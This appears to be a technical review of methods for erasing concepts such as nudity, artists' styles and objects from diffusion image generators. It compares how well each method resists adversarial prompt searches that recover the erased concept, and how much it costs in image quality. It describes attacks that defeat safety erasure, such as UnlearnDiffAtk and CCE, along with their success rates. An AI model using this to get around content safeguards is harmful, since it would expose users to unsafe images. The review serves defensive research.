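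Other FLUX results lack either an attack that searches for prompts to defeat the erased model or a comparable image score. *SafeRoPE* (2026) lowers the rate of unsafe images from FLUX.1-dev from 38.8% to 15.4% on a set of jailbreak prompts and reportedly preserves image quality. The team built those prompts in advance, which makes the test easier than a search aimed at the erased model. *GRACE* (2026), which is unrelated to S-GRACE, compares nudity erasure across several generators using only ordinary prompts. There seem to be no comparable figures for Stable Diffusion 3 under attack.

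Chatthee and colleagues' small FLUX study suggests that the small losses in image quality may not carry over to that model. They erased Barack Obama, Van Gogh and Mickey Mouse, and used CMMD to measure how far each model had moved from the original. ESD removed the targets completely, but its CMMD was 1,511.69 and its Donald Duck no longer looked like Donald Duck. UCE moved the model much less, to 268.42, but a classifier still found the target in 33% of images. Their own method scored 239.61 and 1%, but they did not test it under attack. In *FlowErase-RL*, ESD hardly affected FLUX's image scores, but it also erased little, leaving 70% of the exposed body parts on ordinary prompts.

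## Why does making erasure robust damage unrelated images?

The weights that produce nude bodies also produce faces, clothes and rooms, so an edit that blocks more ways of generating nudity is more likely to damage other images. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues added adversarial training to ESD for nudity. The ASR under UnlearnDiffAtk fell from 73.24% to 43.48%, but FID rose from 18.18 to 26.48. The base model's FID was 16.70, so ordinary erasure had worsened it by about 1.5 points, and making the erasure moderately robust worsened it by another 8.3.

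They suggest that the ESD loss causes the damage, because nothing in it rewards the model for drawing a toilet or a train as it did before. This does limited harm when there is only one phrase to erase, but adversarial training adds a new prompt in each round, and every round changes weights that other images depend on. When they added a loss term that held the model to its old predictions on ordinary prompts, FID came back down to 19.88, but ASR rose to 64.79%, so the model lost nearly three quarters of the robustness it had gained.

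Erasure can cause this damage without adversarial training. When the same team applied ordinary ESD, which doesn't search for hostile prompts, to the text encoder instead of the denoiser, the ASR fell to 3.52% and FID rose to 59.10. Every prompt passes through the text encoder, so a change there can affect every image. The damage seems to depend on how wide a range of prompts the edit affects, and adversarial training is one way to widen that range.

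### Covering more of the concept

A robust method has to erase many variants of a concept, and some of those variants lie close to things the model should keep. Yin and colleagues tested this by doubling the number of adversarial prompts that S-GRACE erases in each round, from 8 to 16. The ASR for nudity fell from 12.68% to 11.97%, while FID rose from 15.01 to 15.96 and the CLIP score fell from 29.44 to 29.21. They conclude that the extra prompts cover more of the target concept and therefore distort more of what surrounds it. This was a poor trade, because attacks succeeded on only one fewer of the 142 test prompts, while FID rose by as much as it had between the base model and standard S-GRACE.

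One pair of runs is weak evidence, but another of their tests supports the same conclusion. S-GRACE has a setting that controls how strongly the search favours prompts close in meaning to the concept. With the setting at zero, the search represented nudity poorly, and the finished model had an ASR of 73.94% and a CLIP score of 31.23. At 0.5 the figures were 37.32% and 30.97, and at the best value, 0.1, they were 12.68% and 29.44. The erasure loss was the same each time, so better coverage of the concept coincided with a lower CLIP score. FID didn't follow the same order. It was 13.36 at zero, 11.98 at 0.5 and 15.01 at 0.1.

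COCO averages don't show which images got worse. *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation* (2024) reports that even ordinary erasure of "nudity" harms images of "woman" and "person". Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) measured the effect for objects in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*. They erased dogs, bears, horses, cats and castles, then prompted each model for related concepts, such as a donkey after erasing horses, and unrelated ones, such as a cactus. They used a CLIP classifier to check whether the requested concept appeared. The table gives each model's success rate as a percentage of the base model's, averaged over the five targets.

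| Method | Target absent when named (%) | Related concepts kept (%) | Unrelated concepts kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 80.6 | 88.6 | 99.3 |
| ESD | 80.7 | 80.6 | 97.0 |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5 | 71.5 | 99.4 |
| RECE | 99.4 | 56.1 | 93.5 |
| STEREO | 99.8 | 18.0 | 70.8 |

AdvUnlearn left the unrelated concepts almost untouched but lost more than a quarter of the related ones. Only STEREO seriously damaged both. For objects, most of the damage therefore falls on concepts related to the erased one, which fits the idea that wider coverage includes them too.

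### Opposing gradients

The gradient of a loss is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so training moves the weights the opposite way. A method with one loss for erasing and another for retaining has two gradients. A small step that improves erasure also improves retention if the cosine of the angle between the two gradients is positive, and makes retention worse if it is negative.

*AEGIS* reports that this cosine, averaged over the network's layers, was negative through many training steps ("some" in its appendix). The method's retention loss is half the squared distance between the current weights and the original ones, so its gradient always points away from the original weights. Because this loss involves no images, the negative cosine is not direct evidence of a conflict between erasing a concept and keeping other images intact.

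A negative cosine between the erasing and retention gradients means that erasure is still moving the weights away from their starting values, as expected while it is working. For example, suppose a model has one weight that starts at 0, with an erasing loss of half the squared distance to 1 and a retention loss of half the squared distance to 0. When the weight reaches 0.4, the erasing gradient is 0.4 − 1 = −0.6 and the retention gradient is 0.4 − 0 = 0.4. The gradients have opposite signs everywhere between 0 and 1, even if no unrelated image changes.

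An ablation in the same paper is better evidence. Removing the step that corrects for opposing gradients (a form of gradient projection) raised the nudity model's ASR from 8.45% to 26.24% and its FID from 17.43 to 19.84. The opposing gradients evidently did some harm, since correcting for them improved both scores.

*Erasing Undesirable Influence in Diffusion Models* (2024), the paper that introduced EraseDiff, used a more relevant gradient, from a loss on retained data. It found that EraseDiff's updates mostly had positive cosines with both the erasing and the retaining gradients, and took this as a sign that the method largely avoids conflict. Yet in Zhang and colleagues' tests, EraseDiff's nudity model was the one that drew much the same image for every prompt. The two papers may have trained it differently, but agreement on a retain set doesn't guarantee that the model will preserve images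 outside that set.

### The erasure target

Part of the damage may come from a poorly chosen erasure target, which is the prediction that the model learns to give for the concept. ESD builds this target from a single word such as "nudity", and *AEGIS* argues that one word represents a whole concept poorly.

The paper compared the noise that the model predicts for "nudity", "naked", "sexual", "erotic" and "impure". In the base model, the predictions for "nudity" and "naked" were close together, and the other three were further away. Erasing "nudity" with ESD moved the predictions for "nudity" and "naked" a long way but changed the other three little. The erased model still produced nudity for 20.42% of plain test prompts.

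*AEGIS* infers that hostile prompts sit near the centre of the family of words related to "nudity", while "nudity" itself sits towards one edge. Steering the model away from "nudity" therefore blocks the hostile prompts only if the weights change a lot, and a change that large also disrupts concepts that should stay. For this reason, *AEGIS* builds its target from a learned input near the centre instead of the word itself.

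A short proof supports one step of this argument, that a more distant target forces a larger change in the model's prediction for the erased prompt. Suppose the base model's predictions for the concept and the target are 10 units apart, and training brings the concept's prediction to within 1 unit of the original target prediction. The concept's prediction must then have moved at least 9 units. The proof doesn't show how much the weights or the predictions for other prompts change.

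The rest of the argument depends on experiments, which support it fairly well. With everything else in the method in place, switching to the learned target cut the ASR for nudity from 52.11% to 8.45%. FID went from 17.54 to 17.43 and the CLIP score stayed at 30.5. Robustness improved greatly with no measurable loss on COCO, so at least some of the damage in other methods is probably avoidable.

### When a broken generator counts as robust

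A model that returns the same blur for every prompt can also pass an attack test, because the detector finds nothing in the blur to flag. These are Zhang and colleagues' results for nudity, including those for ScissorHands, another erasure method they tested.

| Model | ASR (%) | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 100 | 16.70 | 31.1 |
| ESD | 73.24 | 18.18 | 30.2 |
| AdvUnlearn | 21.13 | 19.34 | 29.0 |
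| SalUn | 11.27 | 33.62 | 28.7 |
| ScissorHands | 7.04 | 128.53 | 23.5 |
| EraseDiff | 2.11 | 233.31 | 18.0 |

EraseDiff and ScissorHands would rank first on attack success rate (ASR) alone, but Zhang and colleagues left both out of their main comparison because the images were so poor. Yin and colleagues call such a model "trivially robust". Their two failed versions of S-GRACE both had an ASR of 0%.

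Milder damage can also lower the ASR, and this is harder to spot. Suppose an attack succeeds on half of all prompts, and fine-tuning then ruins one image in five at random. The ASR falls from 50% to 40%, although the model has forgotten nothing specific to the concept. Some of the apparent trade-off between ASR and FID therefore arises because ASR counts a ruined image as a failed attack. For church, ScissorHands and AdvUnlearn have the same ASR, 6%, but FIDs of 68.02 and 18.06.

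### Is the damage unavoidable?

Wang and colleagues offer a proof that it is, at least for concepts that overlap with others inside the model. For each prompt, they record the output of one cross-attention layer halfway through denoising and average it into a single vector, the activation. All the activations that lead to pictures of horses, for example, make up the horse region. They widen every region by a fixed margin and define a concept's overlap, $\kappa$, as the share of its region's volume that also lies inside other concepts' regions. Their estimates, based on 50 prompts per concept, are 0.89 for dog, 0.82 for bear, 0.81 for horse, 0.77 for cat and 0.27 for castle.

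The argument then runs as follows. Suppose that after erasure no prompt yields a horse with a probability above $p$. For a prompt that always gave a horse before, the probability must have dropped by at least $1-p$. Assume that this probability can change by at most $L$ for each unit that the activation moves. The activation must then have moved at least $(1-p)/L$. Since a share $\kappa$ of the horse region also belongs to other concepts, prompts for those concepts must move as well, and their average movement $d$ satisfies

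$$d \;\ge\; \kappa\,\frac{1-p}{L}$$

Wang and colleagues estimate $L$ at about 0.174. With $p = 0.05$, horse activations must move at least 0.95 / 0.174 ≈ 5.5 units. Activations for other concepts must then move an average of at least about 4.4 units when the target is horse and 1.5 when it is castle. If $\kappa$ is above zero, perfect erasure makes perfect preservation impossible.

The proof depends on several assumptions, some better supported than others. The limit $L$ held in hundreds of comparisons between prompts, but all of them were within the base model, whereas the proof compares the base model with the erased one. Another assumption, that erasure must move the target's activations by some minimum amount, fits the measured movements of roughly 6 to 16 units across six methods.

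The theorem's weak point is an assumption, stated only in the appendix, that at least a share $\kappa$ of all prompts for other concepts falls inside the overlap. But $\kappa$ measures the overlap as a share of the horse region, not of the prompts for other concepts. If seven of 1,000 equally common concepts overlapped with horse, they would account for only 0.7% of the prompts for other concepts even if they lay wholly inside the horse region, whereas the proof requires 81%. The assumption might hold among a few close neighbours, but it can't hold across everything a model can draw, so the theorem gives no useful minimum for the average damage.

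The proof also has a gap in how it treats the added margin. It establishes a minimum movement for activations that produce horses, then applies the same minimum to everything within the margin. The justification is that movement varies continuously, but it could still shrink quickly between a horse and a nearby donkey. The proof therefore doesn't settle whether fine-tuning can move one and spare the other, which is the point in dispute.

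Even a sound version of the argument would give a minimum only for movement inside the network, not for FID or the CLIP score. The constant $L$ means that a large change in what appears requires a large movement, but a large movement need not produce a visible change. A donkey's activation could shift by 4 units and still produce a good image of a donkey.

The experiments are more persuasive than the proof, but their results are less consistent than they look. After STEREO erased each target, the share of related concepts that the model kept fell steadily as the overlap rose, from 32.0% for castle to 1.8% for dog. The activations of related concepts moved 75.9 units for castle and 257.0 for dog, almost in proportion to the overlaps of 0.27 and 0.89. But the team measured the overlaps and the movements at different layers. At the layer used for the movements, the overlap is 0.39 for castle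 and 0.36 for cat, yet the activations of related concepts moved three times as far for cat as for castle. For five other targets, with overlaps from 0.37 to 0.83, the share kept fell only from 65.0% to 58.8%, averaged over four methods.

These experiments also don't use optimised attacks. Wang and colleagues estimated the chance of recovery using prompts that hint at the target without naming it, such as a jockey at a racetrack. The target appeared on 3.0% of these prompts with RECE and 3.5% with STEREO, so the two look about equally robust, even though UnlearnDiffAtk, an optimised attack, recovers nudity from RECE on about 65% of prompts. The experiments covered only objects, so the results may not carry over to nudity or painters' styles.

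*SPEED* (2025) considers methods such as UCE that edit a weight matrix by formula, for instance so that "Snoopy" gives the output for "dog". It proves that the error on retained concepts has a lower bound above zero, and notes that this error grows with the number of erased concepts. The same edit acts on every text vector, so in the extreme case where the retained vectors span the whole space, the only edit that leaves them all unchanged is no edit. The bound applies to this kind of edit whether or not the erasure is robust, and doesn't necessarily apply to methods that retrain many layers.

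*TRACE* (2025), by contrast, derives conditions under which a model can lose a concept with minimal side effects. It defines erasure as making the word for the concept behave like a neutral word. That is a much easier goal than resisting every prompt that might bring the concept back, so the two theoretical results don't contradict each other.

### Cases where both scores improve

Zhang and colleagues report five cases in which AdvUnlearn, a robust method, beats ESD, an ordinary one, on both robustness and image quality, so greater robustness does not always require worse images. Each cell gives the ASR under UnlearnDiffAtk, then FID.

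| Erased concept | ESD | AdvUnlearn |
|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | 36% / 18.71 | 2% / 16.96 |
| Church | 60% / 20.95 | 6% / 18.06 |
| Parachute | 58% / 21.40 | 14% / 17.78 |
| Garbage truck | 26% / 24.81 | 8% / 17.92 |
| Tench | 48% / 18.12 | 4% / 17.26 |

AdvUnlearn also has a higher CLIP score in all five cases. Nudity is the exception in their paper, but *AEGIS* beats ESD there on both ASR and FID.

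ESD is a weak baseline because its loss doesn't protect other images, and AdvUnlearn also trains a different network. The comparison shows that ESD does more damage than necessary, but it doesn't show that a model can be made robust without losing image quality. All of these robust models still have an FID 0.26 to 1.36 points higher than the base model's 16.70. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that damage could also be reduced when erasing objects. CPE and STEREO both removed the named target almost completely, but CPE kept 71.9% of related concepts and STEREO only 18.0%. Even if some damage to closely related concepts is unavoidable, STEREO does far more than that.

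### The comparison with image classifiers

Image classifiers trained to withstand attacks also often become less accurate on ordinary pictures. Zhang and colleagues cite work that found that adding unlabelled images to adversarial training can improve both accuracy and robustness. They modelled their retain set of ordinary prompts on those extra images. In the denoiser, however, the retain set restored image quality but reduced robustness.

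The analogy probably fails because the two tasks have different requirements. A classifier should give the same answer for a cat with or without adversarial noise, so more examples of cats can help in both cases. An erased model must change its response to "horse" but keep its response to "donkey", even though the network represents the two similarly. Extra examples of donkeys help only to preserve "donkey", and they may make "horse" harder to erase.

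The trade-off also depends on which network the method trains. Moving the same training from the denoiser to the text encoder reduced the ASR for nudity from 64.79% to 21.13% and slightly improved FID, from 19.88 to 19.34.

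## How do retention penalties work, and what do they buy?

When nudity is erased from Stable Diffusion v1.4, a retention penalty can undo most of the damage to image quality, but it usually lets more attacks succeed. How many more depends on which network the method trains and what it holds in place. Some methods hold the denoiser's predictions for a list of ordinary prompts. Others hold the weights, the text encoder's output or a set of directions inside the cross-attention layers.

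### Matching the base model's predictions

AdvUnlearn has the most direct penalty. It compares the model under training with a frozen copy of the base model on ordinary prompts, and adds the difference to the erasing loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \ell_{\text{ESD}}(\theta, c^{*}) + \gamma\; \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{c} \sim \mathcal{C}_{\text{retain}}}\Big[\big\|\epsilon_{\theta}(x_t,\tilde{c},t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,\tilde{c},t)\big\|_2^2\Big]$$

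Here $c^{*}$ is the hostile prompt that the search found in the current round, $\theta^*$ are the frozen weights, $\mathcal{C}_{\text{retain}}$ is the retain set, and $\gamma$ is the penalty weight.

When the target is nudity, each training round begins with the 30-step search for a hostile prompt, and the program computes the ESD loss for that prompt. It then draws five prompts at random from a retain set of 243, each made up of "a photo of" and an object's name, and both copies of the model predict the noise for them. The program adds 0.3 times the average squared difference between the two sets of predictions to the loss, and the optimiser adjusts the weights once. Over 1,000 rounds, each retained prompt comes up about 20 times.

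The penalty has no effect in the first round, when the two copies are identical, and little effect while the changes are small. A difference of 0.1 between the two predictions in one coordinate adds 0.01 to the penalty before weighting, and a difference of 0.2 adds 0.04. The model can therefore drift a little on every prompt, and the penalty mainly prevents large changes.

Zhang and colleagues tested the parts of the method on nudity, where the base model has an FID of 16.70.

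| Network trained | Adversarial training | Penalty | ASR (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoiser | no | no | 73.24 | 18.18 |
| Denoiser | yes | no | 43.48 | 26.48 |
| Denoiser | yes | yes | 64.79 | 19.88 |
| Text encoder | no | no | 3.52 | 59.10 |
| Text encoder | yes | yes | 21.13 | 19.34 |

When applied to the denoiser, the retention penalty left the model only slightly more robust than ordinary ESD, with a worse FID. When applied to the text encoder, it improved FID by almost 40 points, removing about 94% of the damage, and raised the ASR by less than 18 points, so the model kept most of its robustness.

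The text-encoder comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, because the two runs also differ in adversarial training. On the denoiser, adversarial training lowered ASR and raised FID. If it does the same on the text encoder, the penalty alone lowered FID by more than 40 points and raised ASR by more than 18 points. Zhang and colleagues don't explain in detail why the penalty works better on the text encoder, but they point to earlier work which found that the components with the most influence on what appears in an image are concentrated there.

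They also varied the weight $\gamma$ on the text encoder. At 0.1, the model had a CLIP score of 28.2 and an ASR of 13.18% (presumably 13.38%, which would be 19 of 142 prompts). At the default of 0.3, it had 29.0 and 21.13%, and at 0.7 it had 30.0 and 36.63%. The tradeoff worsened as the weight rose, with each extra CLIP point adding about 10 points of ASR between 0.1 and 0.3 and more than 15 between 0.3 and 0.7. Even at 0.7, the CLIP score was 1.1 points below the base model's.

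### Penalising changes to the weights

*AEGIS* penalises half the squared distance from the original weights instead of using retained prompts. The gradient of that penalty, $g_r = \theta - \theta^*$, is the displacement of the weights so far. AEGIS adds a multiple of $g_r$ to the erasing gradient $g_e$ only when the two gradients oppose each other, and recalculates the multiple each time, whereas an ordinary penalty would add a fixed multiple at every step.

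The multiple, $\lambda$, comes from a condition on the combined gradient $g_e + \lambda g_r$. A training step moves the weights against this gradient. For the step to take the weights neither further from their starting point nor back towards it, the combined gradient must be at right angles to the displacement:

$$(g_e + \lambda g_r)\cdot g_r = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \lambda = -\frac{g_e \cdot g_r}{\|g_r\|^2}$$

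AEGIS multiplies this value by a number $\omega$ between 0 and 1 so it can apply only part of the correction. If $g_e \cdot g_r$ is zero or positive, it sets $\lambda$ to zero and uses only the erasing gradient.

For example, if training has moved a model's two weights by (2, 0), then $g_r = (2, 0)$. If the erasing gradient is $g_e = (-3, -4)$, the dot product of the two is −6 and the squared length of $g_r$ is 4, so $\lambda = 1.5$. With $\omega = 1$, the combined gradient is (−3, −4) + 1.5 × (2, 0) = (0, −4). At a learning rate of 0.1, the step leaves the weights displaced by (2, 0.4), a distance of 2.04 from their original values. The erasing gradient alone would have left them displaced by (2.3, 0.4), a distance of 2.33. With $\omega = 0.5$, the displacement would be (2.15, 0.4), a distance of 2.19.

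The correction slows erasure. To a first approximation, the erasing loss falls in proportion to the dot product of $g_e$ and the combined gradient, which is 16 in this example, compared with 25 for an uncorrected step. The paper's appendix says instead that the projection trims the retention gradient and leaves the erasing gradient's full effect intact. That doesn't match the formula, which would give 25 here if the appendix were right.

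The length of the displacement also doesn't affect the combined gradient. If the weights had moved by only (0.002, 0), $\lambda$ would be a thousand times larger and the combined gradient would still be (0, −4). An ordinary penalty starts weak and grows as the weights move further, but this correction would be at full strength almost from the first step. That could stop the model from learning to erase at all, so AEGIS starts with $\omega = 0$ and changes it in steps of 0.1.

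According to the paper, $\omega$ rises gradually as the gradients begin to conflict. The published update rule does raise $\omega$ when a conflict follows a step without one, but it generally lowers $\omega$ when two conflicting steps come in a row, because less correction would have made erasure faster. So $\omega$ may go up and down instead of climbing steadily to 1.

The ablations for nudity, measured with UnlearnDiffAtk, are as follows.

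| Version of AEGIS | ASR (%) | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 8.45 | 17.43 | 30.5 |
| $\omega$ fixed at 1 | 14.08 | 17.31 | 30.8 |
| Weight penalty without the correction | 26.24 | 19.84 | 28.4 |
| Without the learned erasure target | 52.11 | 17.54 | 30.5 |

Fixing $\omega$ at 1 slightly improved the images and let eight more of the 142 attacks succeed, as the formula would suggest. Removing the correction made all three scores worse. This is harder to explain, because a penalty that pulls the model's weights back toward their original values should at least protect the images. The result presumably depends on the weight given to the uncorrected penalty, and the ablation included only one value. A well-chosen weight might close part of the gap.

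All of these versions include some form of retention, so the table doesn't show the weight penalty's total effect. Replacing it with retained COCO prompts made the scores slightly worse. The version without the learned target comes closest to a direct comparison with AdvUnlearn, because it is essentially AdvUnlearn on the denoiser with a different retention method. Its ASR is 52.11%, compared with 64.79% for AdvUnlearn, and its FID is 17.54, compared with 19.88. *AEGIS* gives AdvUnlearn's FID as 19.34, but that figure seems to belong to the text-encoder version. Using 19.88 instead slightly increases AEGIS's advantage.

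### What the AEGIS theorems assume

*AEGIS* proves one theorem about erasure and one about retention. The erasure theorem shows that if the erasing loss is smooth and convex (bowl-shaped) and the steps are small, training reaches a minimum of that loss unless the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions before then. In that case, with $\omega = 1$, the correction cancels the whole step and erasure stops. The paper acknowledges that the loss of a real denoiser isn't convex and offers the theorem as guidance for designing the method rather than as a description of training.

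The retention theorem states that a corrected step leaves the weights closer to the original than an uncorrected one. It assumes that the curvature of the retention loss has a lower bound $\ell$ and an upper bound $L$, with $\ell < L$, and it also requires

$$\ell \;\ge\; L\,\frac{\|g_e - g_r\|^2}{\|g_e + g_r\|^2}$$

When the gradients conflict, this fraction is greater than 1. In the example above it is 41/17, or about 2.4. The theorem would then require $\ell$ to be both smaller and larger than $L$, so it can't apply in the only cases where AEGIS makes a correction. A further condition adds $2/\alpha$ to the right-hand side, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. At the paper's learning rate of 0.00001, this term is 200,000, while the curvature of this retention loss is 1.

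The conclusion still holds for plain gradient steps, by Pythagoras' theorem, because the correction removes the part of the step that leads directly away from the starting point. But AEGIS uses the Adam optimiser, which rescales each coordinate separately, so its steps are only roughly perpendicular to the displacement. The result also concerns only distances between weights, and two weight changes of the same size can affect the images very differently, so the case for the method depends on the measured scores.

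### Holding anchor phrases in place

S-GRACE trains only the text encoder and compares its outputs with those of a frozen copy, without running the denoiser. Its loss has an erasing term, a surrogate term that keeps the erased prompts meaningful, and an anchor term that protects other phrases:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\Big\{\underbrace{1+\cos\!\big(T(c_{\text{tar}}),T_\theta(c_i)\big)}_{\text{erasing}} + \alpha\,\underbrace{\big[1-\cos\!\big(T(c_i),T_\theta(c_i)\big)\big]}_{\text{surrogate}}\Big\} + \frac{\beta}{Q}\sum_{j=1}^{Q}\underbrace{\big\|T(a_j)-T_\theta(a_j)\big\|^2}_{\text{anchor}}$$

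$T$ is the frozen encoder and $T_\theta$ is the one being trained. The $c_i$ are eight adversarial inputs found by the search, $c_{\text{tar}}$ is the concept's name, and the $a_j$ are 16 anchor phrases. Yin and colleagues get the anchors by asking GPT-4 for keywords that often appear alongside the concept but are unrelated to it. They set both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 1.2.

The erasing term is smallest when a hostile input's new vector points directly away from the original vector for "nudity", while the surrogate term is smallest when the input's vector doesn't change. If the encoder could place each vector freely, the best new vector would point along $\alpha a - t$, where $t$ and $a$ are the original vectors for the concept and the hostile input, both scaled to length 1. This is the direction of the old vector, scaled by $\alpha$, with the concept vector subtracted.

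For example, if $t = (1, 0)$ and $a = (0.8, 0.6)$, the two overlap heavily, and the best direction is 1.2 × (0.8, 0.6) − (1, 0) = (−0.04, 0.72), almost at right angles to the concept. This removes the overlap with nudity and keeps the rest of the input's meaning. Without the surrogate term, the best direction would be (−1, 0) for every hostile input, whatever else it described. The denoiser has probably never generated an image from such a vector.

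The anchor term is stricter than it looks because S-GRACE doesn't change the denoiser. If a prompt's text vectors stay the same, the model produces exactly the same picture from the same starting noise, unless the vectors for the empty prompt used in guidance change. The text encoder also processes that empty prompt, and a change there would affect every picture.

Removing the surrogate term or the anchor term produced the two failed nudity models mentioned earlier, each with an ASR of 0%, an FID of about 90 and a CLIP score of about 16.

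The model collapsed without the surrogate term even though the anchor term was still at full weight. The anchor term's sixteen fixed phrases evidently couldn't protect the thousands of other prompts in the COCO test when nothing constrained where the erasing term pushed the hostile inputs. So a good deal of S-GRACE's protection comes from the choice of where to send the erased concept rather than from the list of things to keep.

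### Projecting around the retained concepts

*To Erase, or Not to Erase* (Saha, Anguluri and Gaur, 2026) introduces PARSE, a method that protects other concepts without a penalty in a training loss. PARSE uses a formula to remove directions from the cross-attention layers. Before doing so, it strips those directions of anything they share with concepts the model should keep.

In a cross-attention layer, each text vector gives rise to a key, which determines where in the picture a word has an effect, and a value, which carries the information that the layer adds there. PARSE edits the values. Let the columns of $R$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span the retained concepts' values, and let the columns of $E$ be the values of the words to erase. PARSE multiplies every value vector by

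$$P = I - \hat{E}\hat{E}^{\top}, \qquad \hat{E} = \text{orth}\big((I - RR^{\top})E\big)$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and "orth" converts the columns into perpendicular unit vectors. The factor $I - RR^{\top}$ deletes the part of each erased direction that lies among the retained ones.

Suppose each value has two coordinates. "Person", which the model should keep, is (1, 0), and "nudity", which it should erase, is (0.6, 0.8). Projecting out the nudity direction directly would turn "person" into (1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48), which is a fifth shorter and points in a different direction. PARSE first subtracts the person part from "nudity", which leaves (0, 0.8), or (0, 1) as a unit vector. Removing that direction sets the second coordinate of every value to zero, so "person" stays at (1, 0) and "nudity" becomes (0.6, 0).

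So the retained concept survives, as does the part of nudity that overlaps with "person". If the erased concept lay entirely within the retained directions, the formula would remove nothing.

This could be a practical problem, because PARSE retains almost all of the text encoder's vocabulary. It ranks each word by how closely its effect on the denoiser matches the target concept's. From the top 1,000 or so, it selects for erasure the words whose sample images show the concept. It retains all the others, about 40,000 on average. Stable Diffusion v1.4's text vectors have only 768 coordinates, and the values are linear functions of these vectors. Forty thousand such vectors almost certainly span the entire space, which would leave no direction to erase. Since PARSE does erase concepts, it must in practice protect far fewer directions than this description suggests.

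After the initial edit, PARSE searches up to five times for an input that revives the concept. It scales the input's value vector to length 1 and removes the parts that lie along retained or already erased directions. If the remainder is longer than 0.6, PARSE erases its direction as well. For example, if the retained concept "person" is (1, 0, 0) and PARSE has already erased (0, 1, 0), an input at (0.6, 0, 0.8) has a remainder of length 0.8, so PARSE erases the third direction. An input at about (0.9, 0, 0.44) has a remainder of length 0.44, so PARSE doesn't erase it, even though it revives the concept. The threshold therefore favors retention over robustness when an input consists mostly of retained material.

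Saha and colleagues compared the complete method with a version that lacks only the protective step. Each cell gives the score without the step, then with it. The base model has an FID of 14.23 and a CLIP score of 31.36.

| Erased concept | ASR, CCE (%) | ASR, UnlearnDiffAtk (%) | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 4.20 → 3.41 | 6.20 → 5.41 | 15.20 → 14.24 | 30.70 → 31.30 |
| Van Gogh | 7.50 → 6.02 | 1.50 → 0.00 | 14.40 → 14.30 | 31.25 → 31.35 |
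| Garbage truck | 10.50 → 8.58 | 2.00 → 0.00 | 14.55 → 14.42 | 31.18 → 31.29 |

The protective step recovered nearly all the lost FID for nudity, while for Van Gogh and garbage trucks there was little to recover. The ASR also fell in every case, which is surprising because the geometry means that a protected edit leaves more of the concept in the model. Without the repeated search, the step raised the ASR for nudity by two points under each of three attacks, but lowered it for Van Gogh and garbage trucks.

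These figures call for some caution. Most of the ablation's attack rates are whole or half percentages, unlike the complete method's, so the ablation may have used a coarser test. The paper also says it computes FID against the unedited model's images, but the unedited model would then score about 0, not the reported 14.23.

In the same paper's comparison of PARSE with AdvUnlearn, the two methods were equally robust to UnlearnDiffAtk for nudity, with attack success rates of 5.41% and 5.42%. CCE succeeded 67.68% of the time against AdvUnlearn, compared with 3.41% against PARSE. AdvUnlearn had an FID of 15.82 and a CLIP score of 28.23. If other teams can reproduce these results, they suggest that protecting retained directions reduces robustness very little.

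### Receler, STEREO and DUO

Receler, another robust method, doesn't fit neatly into these families. As Saha and colleagues describe it, Receler uses attention maps to locate the concept in the image, and a regularisation term penalises any output from its added modules elsewhere. The penalty therefore protects the background of the image rather than a list of other concepts.

STEREO first searches for hostile inputs, then erases them in one final pass. The loss includes an anchor concept to offset the push away from those inputs. Yin and colleagues timed the search at 33 minutes and the erasure at seven. The anchor seems to give limited protection, since STEREO kept only 18% of related concepts in Wang and colleagues' tests. In Saha and colleagues' comparison, STEREO's FID after nudity erasure was 2.48 points above the base model's.

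DUO (2024) trains the model on pairs of images, each made up of an unsafe picture and a safe version of the same scene. From what the two images share, such as the room or the lighting, the model learns what to preserve. DUO also penalises changes to the model's output in general.

### Data, compute and tuning

The four main methods need very different resources.

| Method | What it holds in place | Data for retention | Work per concept | Retention settings |
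|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvUnlearn | Noise predictions | 243 prompts | 19.5 hours | $\gamma$ = 0.3 for nudity, 0.5 for styles and objects |
| AEGIS | Weights | None | 1,000 rounds with one-step searches | $\omega$ adjusts itself in steps of 0.1 |
| S-GRACE | Text encoder's output | 16 phrases | 4 minutes | $\alpha$ = $\beta$ = 1.2 |
| PARSE | Directions in the values | Index of the whole vocabulary | 10.7 minutes | Threshold of 0.6 |

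The times for AdvUnlearn and S-GRACE come from Yin and colleagues, and the time for PARSE from its own paper, on one H100 graphics card. PARSE also has to build an index once for each base model, which took about 4.9 hours on eight H100s. That is a lot of computing for a single concept, but the same index can be reused for every later concept.

Retention accounts for only a small part of AdvUnlearn's 19.5 hours. Judging by the round times Zhang and colleagues measured, each of the 30 search steps takes about 2.3 seconds, which leaves roughly 10 seconds a round, or an eighth of the total, for the erasing loss and the penalty together. A faster penalty would therefore hardly speed up AdvUnlearn. S-GRACE is faster at both searching and erasing, because it searches for far fewer hostile inputs and its erasing loss never uses the denoiser.

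AdvUnlearn is harder to tune because its results depend heavily on $\gamma$. Zhang and colleagues searched for the best weight between 0 and 1 and chose a different value for nudity than for styles and objects. At 19.5 hours a run, trying seven weights for a new concept would take nearly six days on one GPU. AEGIS avoids this search because it calculates the correction's strength at each step.

PARSE appears to need little tuning. When Saha and colleagues varied the threshold from 0.4 to 0.8 for nudity erasure, FID stayed between 14.21 and 14.26, and the ASR under UnlearnDiffAtk stayed between 5.41% and 5.54%. The published ablation for S-GRACE sets $\alpha$ and $\beta$ only to 0 or 1.2, so it doesn't show how much a slightly stronger anchor term would reduce robustness.

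## Which prompts should the retain set contain?

A retain set works poorly if its prompts are too far from the erased concept or too close to it. If they are too far, the penalty mostly protects images that erasure wasn't going to change. If they are too close, it preserves part of the erased concept, which attacks can then recover. In nudity erasure, changing only the retained prompts has moved the attack success rate (ASR) by as much as 30 percentage points, with a much smaller effect on image quality.

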